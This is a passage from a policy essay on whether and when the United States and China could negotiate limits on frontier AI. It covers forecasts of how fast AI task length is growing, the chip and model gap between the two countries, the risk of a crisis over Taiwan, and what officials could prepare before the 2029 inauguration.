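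If the best model in December 2026 can handle a task that takes a person 16 hours, a 16-fold increase would bring that to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. An 84-fold increase would bring it to 1,344 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. The 16-hour starting point is probably too low, because METR estimated in the spring that an early version of Claude Mythos could handle tasks of "at least" that length.

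Nobody knows how much too low the figure is. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models have already passed that point. Progress could also slow if developers run short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up if AI systems help with research. The calculation assumes that a past rate continues and is not evidence that it will.

Task length also doesn't measure danger. The studies McGuire cites for his claim that models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election measured how long a task a model could complete, and a model that can work on tasks 84 times as long is not 84 times as dangerous. Some dangers depend on whether a model reaches a certain level of ability. Once a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, for example, being able to work for another month may add little to that risk.

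If AI systems could complete longer tasks, negotiators would still have different issues to discuss. A system that can work alone for a day might carry out part of a cyberattack, while one that can work alone for several months might run a whole research project, including a project to build its successor.

The technology would keep changing during the negotiation as well:

| Date | Days from 4 December 2026 | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 196 days |
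|---|---|---|---|
| Inauguration, 20 January 2029 | 778 | 84 times | 16 times |
| Early signature, 20 April 2030 | 1,233 | about 1,100 times | 78 times |
| Late signature, 20 June 2031 | 1,659 | about 12,600 times | about 350 times |

The numbers in the last row are too large to take literally, and few people would expect either rate to hold that long. But the second column shows that more than half the wait for a late agreement would come after the inauguration. Time saved in the negotiation is therefore worth as much as time saved by starting under Trump.

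### Fast and slow forecasts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, warned in the autumn of 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Common Dreams reported this alongside a similar warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on 22 November that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. Fithian wanted developers to stop training new frontier models immediately and the government to negotiate a deal with China.

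Hinton's "maybe a year" would end around November 2027, 14 months before the inauguration. He was talking about American legislation, and the phrase is more a warning than a calculated forecast. If he is right, though, a negotiation that began in 2029 could no longer prevent the most dangerous systems from being built. The two governments would have to discuss who held copies of them, which ones to shut down and how to warn other countries.

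In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, ten months before the next president takes office. It also said it had already built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. The target may reflect ambition as much as evidence. But if OpenAI met it, a new president who proposed limiting automated research would be asking American developers to give up a tool they already relied on every day.

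The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenarios of very rapid progress, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that task length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At 4.5 months, it would grow about 51-fold before the inauguration. A president facing such growth would need an agreement that officials could revise within weeks, because limits agreed in the spring might be outdated by autumn.

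Other forecasters expect much slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and forecasters with good records, asked its expert panel in April and May 2026 when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median answer was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. On that view, even a treaty that took until 2033 would come about 17 years before the technology.

However, the panel used a demanding definition, under which a system had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could break into a power grid long before it could replace the best lawyers and architects. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its survey is a good reason to doubt Hinton's deadline, but it does not show that agreements on cyberattacks or biological weapons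 can wait.

Some sceptics doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), argued that successive OpenAI models had improved little on real research tasks from within the company. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

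If the sceptics are right, the AI industry would still need many researchers and very large data centres in 2029, so inspectors could still look for the data centres and employees could report violations. Waiting would then do much less harm than the growth figures suggest.

Officials cannot know in advance which forecast is right. If they spend 2027 and 2028 preparing for an agreement and progress is slow, they will have wasted some time and money. Doing nothing would be a worse mistake if progress is fast, because the next president may then have nothing useful left to negotiate.

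### The gap between American and Chinese models

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and American companies developed every model that led the field in that period.

More recent tests suggest a similar gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's next model was the best open-weight system on Epoch's index of cyber abilities, and that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

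Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the technology gap between the US and China "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Rankings also change quickly. The same article reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on a widely used index from the research company Artificial Analysis.

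The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that it could reach nine months, for two reasons. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has lost access to rented chips, and American companies have made it harder to use their models for distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of a better one. Several Chinese companies deny that they depend on distillation, but three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation in September.

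Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between August and late November, so scores from before and after are not comparable, though they seem to show a much larger change. In August, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. The November chip rule had been in force for only about two weeks at the start of December, too short a time to judge its lasting effect.

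A lag of several months matters less over a two-year wait than it does today. If OpenAI built its automated researcher on schedule in March 2028 and Chinese companies were still seven months behind, the Chinese companies would have one by October, before the American election. If they were nine months behind, they would have one by December. Either way, both countries would have the technology when the next president took office.

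More people may also have access to frontier AI by then. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights 11 days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese developers sometimes hold back, as Zhipu did when it waited longer to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber abilities. But an agreement signed in 2030 would not affect models that had already been published.

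China Focus makes a related argument for acting soon. About two dozen organisations across both countries are now at the frontier, few enough for the two governments to deal with each directly. The essay predicts that a rule agreed in five years might no longer bind the people who matter, because many more people would by then be able to run or adapt capable models. That seems right for dangers that a small group could cause with an existing model, but less convincing for the largest training runs, which may still be affordable only to a few companies in 2031.

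### Chinese chips

How long the gap lasts will depend partly on how many advanced chips China can make. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but warned that the Chinese would then "make them themselves".

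The best Chinese AI chip designs are far behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. At the low precision that companies use to run models, the Huawei chip can do about 2 quadrillion operations a second and the Nvidia chip 50 quadrillion. The Nvidia chip also has twice as much memory and can read from it about five times as fast.

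China could partly make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, but there is little reliable public information about its output. McGuire estimated that China would make about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Even if that figure doubled every year, it would be only 8 percent in 2028. In that case, the United States would still have chips worth offering in 2029, unless smuggling, rented computing power and licensed sales had already met China's needs.

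Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other strengths would not close the gap soon. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but most of it goes to industry, and extra power would help little without advanced chips and memory. Chinese researchers are also not leaving American institutions in large numbers. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

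### What parity would do to a bargain

If Chinese companies caught up, the two governments would find it easier to agree on what "equal" limits meant. Washington now has reason to prefer a freeze, and Beijing has reason to prefer a ceiling. Once both countries' largest training runs were the same size, a freeze would set the same limit as a ceiling at that size.

But parity would also take away much of what an American president could offer. If China had enough chips of its own, it would not restrain its companies in return for more chips, and Washington could not threaten to leave it further behind. The president could still offer to stop American companies if Beijing stopped Chinese ones. That offer would be worth more to Beijing than it is today, because Chinese companies could no longer simply follow American progress.

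Ryan Hass, a China specialist, thought in 2025 that parity was coming whatever Washington did. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, he wrote that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He expected the two countries to run "side-by-side" from then on. That has not happened so far. Chinese models were still about half a year behind in later tests. A small difference in scores can mean a lag of months when each new model improves only slightly on the last.

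A wider US lead would not necessarily help either. McGuire expects Beijing to accept limits once it has lost hope of catching up. But China Books Review warns that China has more reason for sabotage the further behind it believes it is. According to the same source, China is also more likely than the United States to nationalise its AI companies. That would make the companies harder to monitor, though Beijing could more easily make them comply with an agreement.

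The United States might also refuse to slow down no matter how large its lead became. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because people who fear losing the race treat any sign of Chinese progress as a reason to keep going. If she is right, a president who waits for a comfortable lead may wait forever. Agreeing on a figure in advance, such as a 12-month lead on a named test, would at least let Congress and the public see when the United States had reached it.

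Neither government can count on gaining from the delay. It would help the United States if US controls hold and the US lead over China grows, but China could instead catch up before anyone asks it to stop. Criminals and terrorists gain in both cases, because more capable models will be available to download every few months.

### An accident or a crisis over Taiwan

A serious AI accident could lead to an agreement before January 2029. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to an agreement on a hotline within eight months and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten. On that timetable, if an accident happened in the summer of 2027, Trump could sign an agreement by the spring of 2028, and the next president would have to maintain it.

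Trump may already have responded to smaller failures. When he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November, KJZZ noted that he was under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States and had replaced the White House's cyber director. Trump said of AI, "Problem is, it may be too super." He had been much more dismissive of its dangers in September, though nobody has shown that the outages changed his mind.

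Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects deadly mistakes by military AI to happen repeatedly until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he adds that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. He wants governments to develop these scenarios before they pay "a terrible price".

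Whether an accident brought the governments together would depend on who was hurt and whose system was responsible. If an American AI agent shut down an American power grid, Trump could go to Xi with a shared problem. If the same agent shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese officials would first want to know whether someone had ordered an attack. And if criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to kill Americans, Congress might demand sanctions instead of talks. The incident channel could help in the last two cases, but only if it was already working.

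An agreement reached in a panic might also be a poor one. The leaders could order a temporary halt at known data centres, but public pressure to restart AI services could end the halt before negotiators agreed on a replacement.

A crisis over Taiwan would more probably end talks. At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States must handle the issue properly to avoid serious turbulence in relations, according to the Chinese account reported by the Polish radio station RMF24 in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). According to the same account, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Beijing wants him to openly oppose it.

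Taiwan will elect a president in January 2028 and inaugurate the winner in May, both during Trump's last year in office. Beijing suspended the maritime talks for 20 months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If it suspended the AI talks for as long over a dispute in July 2028, they would not resume until March 2030, just before the early date for a signed agreement.

A war over Taiwan would change the bargain. A blockade or invasion would probably stop TSMC from supplying most new chips to American and Chinese companies, so AI development might slow in both countries even without an agreement. The two governments would also be far more likely to use their existing AI systems as weapons, and neither would let the other inspect its data centres.

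### What could be ready by the inauguration

Careful preparation could reduce the time a new president needs to reach an agreement from 29 months, as under Carter, to 15, as under Obama. Over the 14 months saved, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 11-fold at the faster rate and between four- and fivefold at the slower one. Governments would have to start building verification tools now to have any ready by April 2030, but much of the other preparation needs only a few officials and specialists.

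R. David Edelman, in the Brookings collection, credits unofficial talks with helping to prepare the Lima statement of 2024. He recalls that around 2020, serious defence officials in each capital suspected the other side of putting AI at or near the controls of its nuclear weapons. Specialists outside government kept discussing the subject through Republican and Democratic administrations. Similar groups could now draft definitions for a frontier AI agreement and find out which ones Chinese experts would reject.

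China Focus proposes, as a possible starting point, that no AI system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. CAISI and its Chinese counterpart would jointly define "iteration", "help" and "autonomous". They could practise on Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI already tests. If a Chinese institute repeated the GLM-5.2 assessment and published its results, both governments would learn how far their methods agreed without either revealing secrets.

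Nobody knows which country will be ahead in 2029, so the most useful drafts would work with either in the lead. One example is a proposal in China Books Review for a defensive pause whenever a model crosses an agreed threshold. The United States would observe the pause while it led, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. An American president could defend that rule whether the United States was nine months ahead or had no lead at all.

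Trump's officials could also agree with Beijing on a date in spring 2029 for the next session of the dialogue. The new president could then continue the talks without having to ask China for a meeting, and would have to cancel one to let them lapse.
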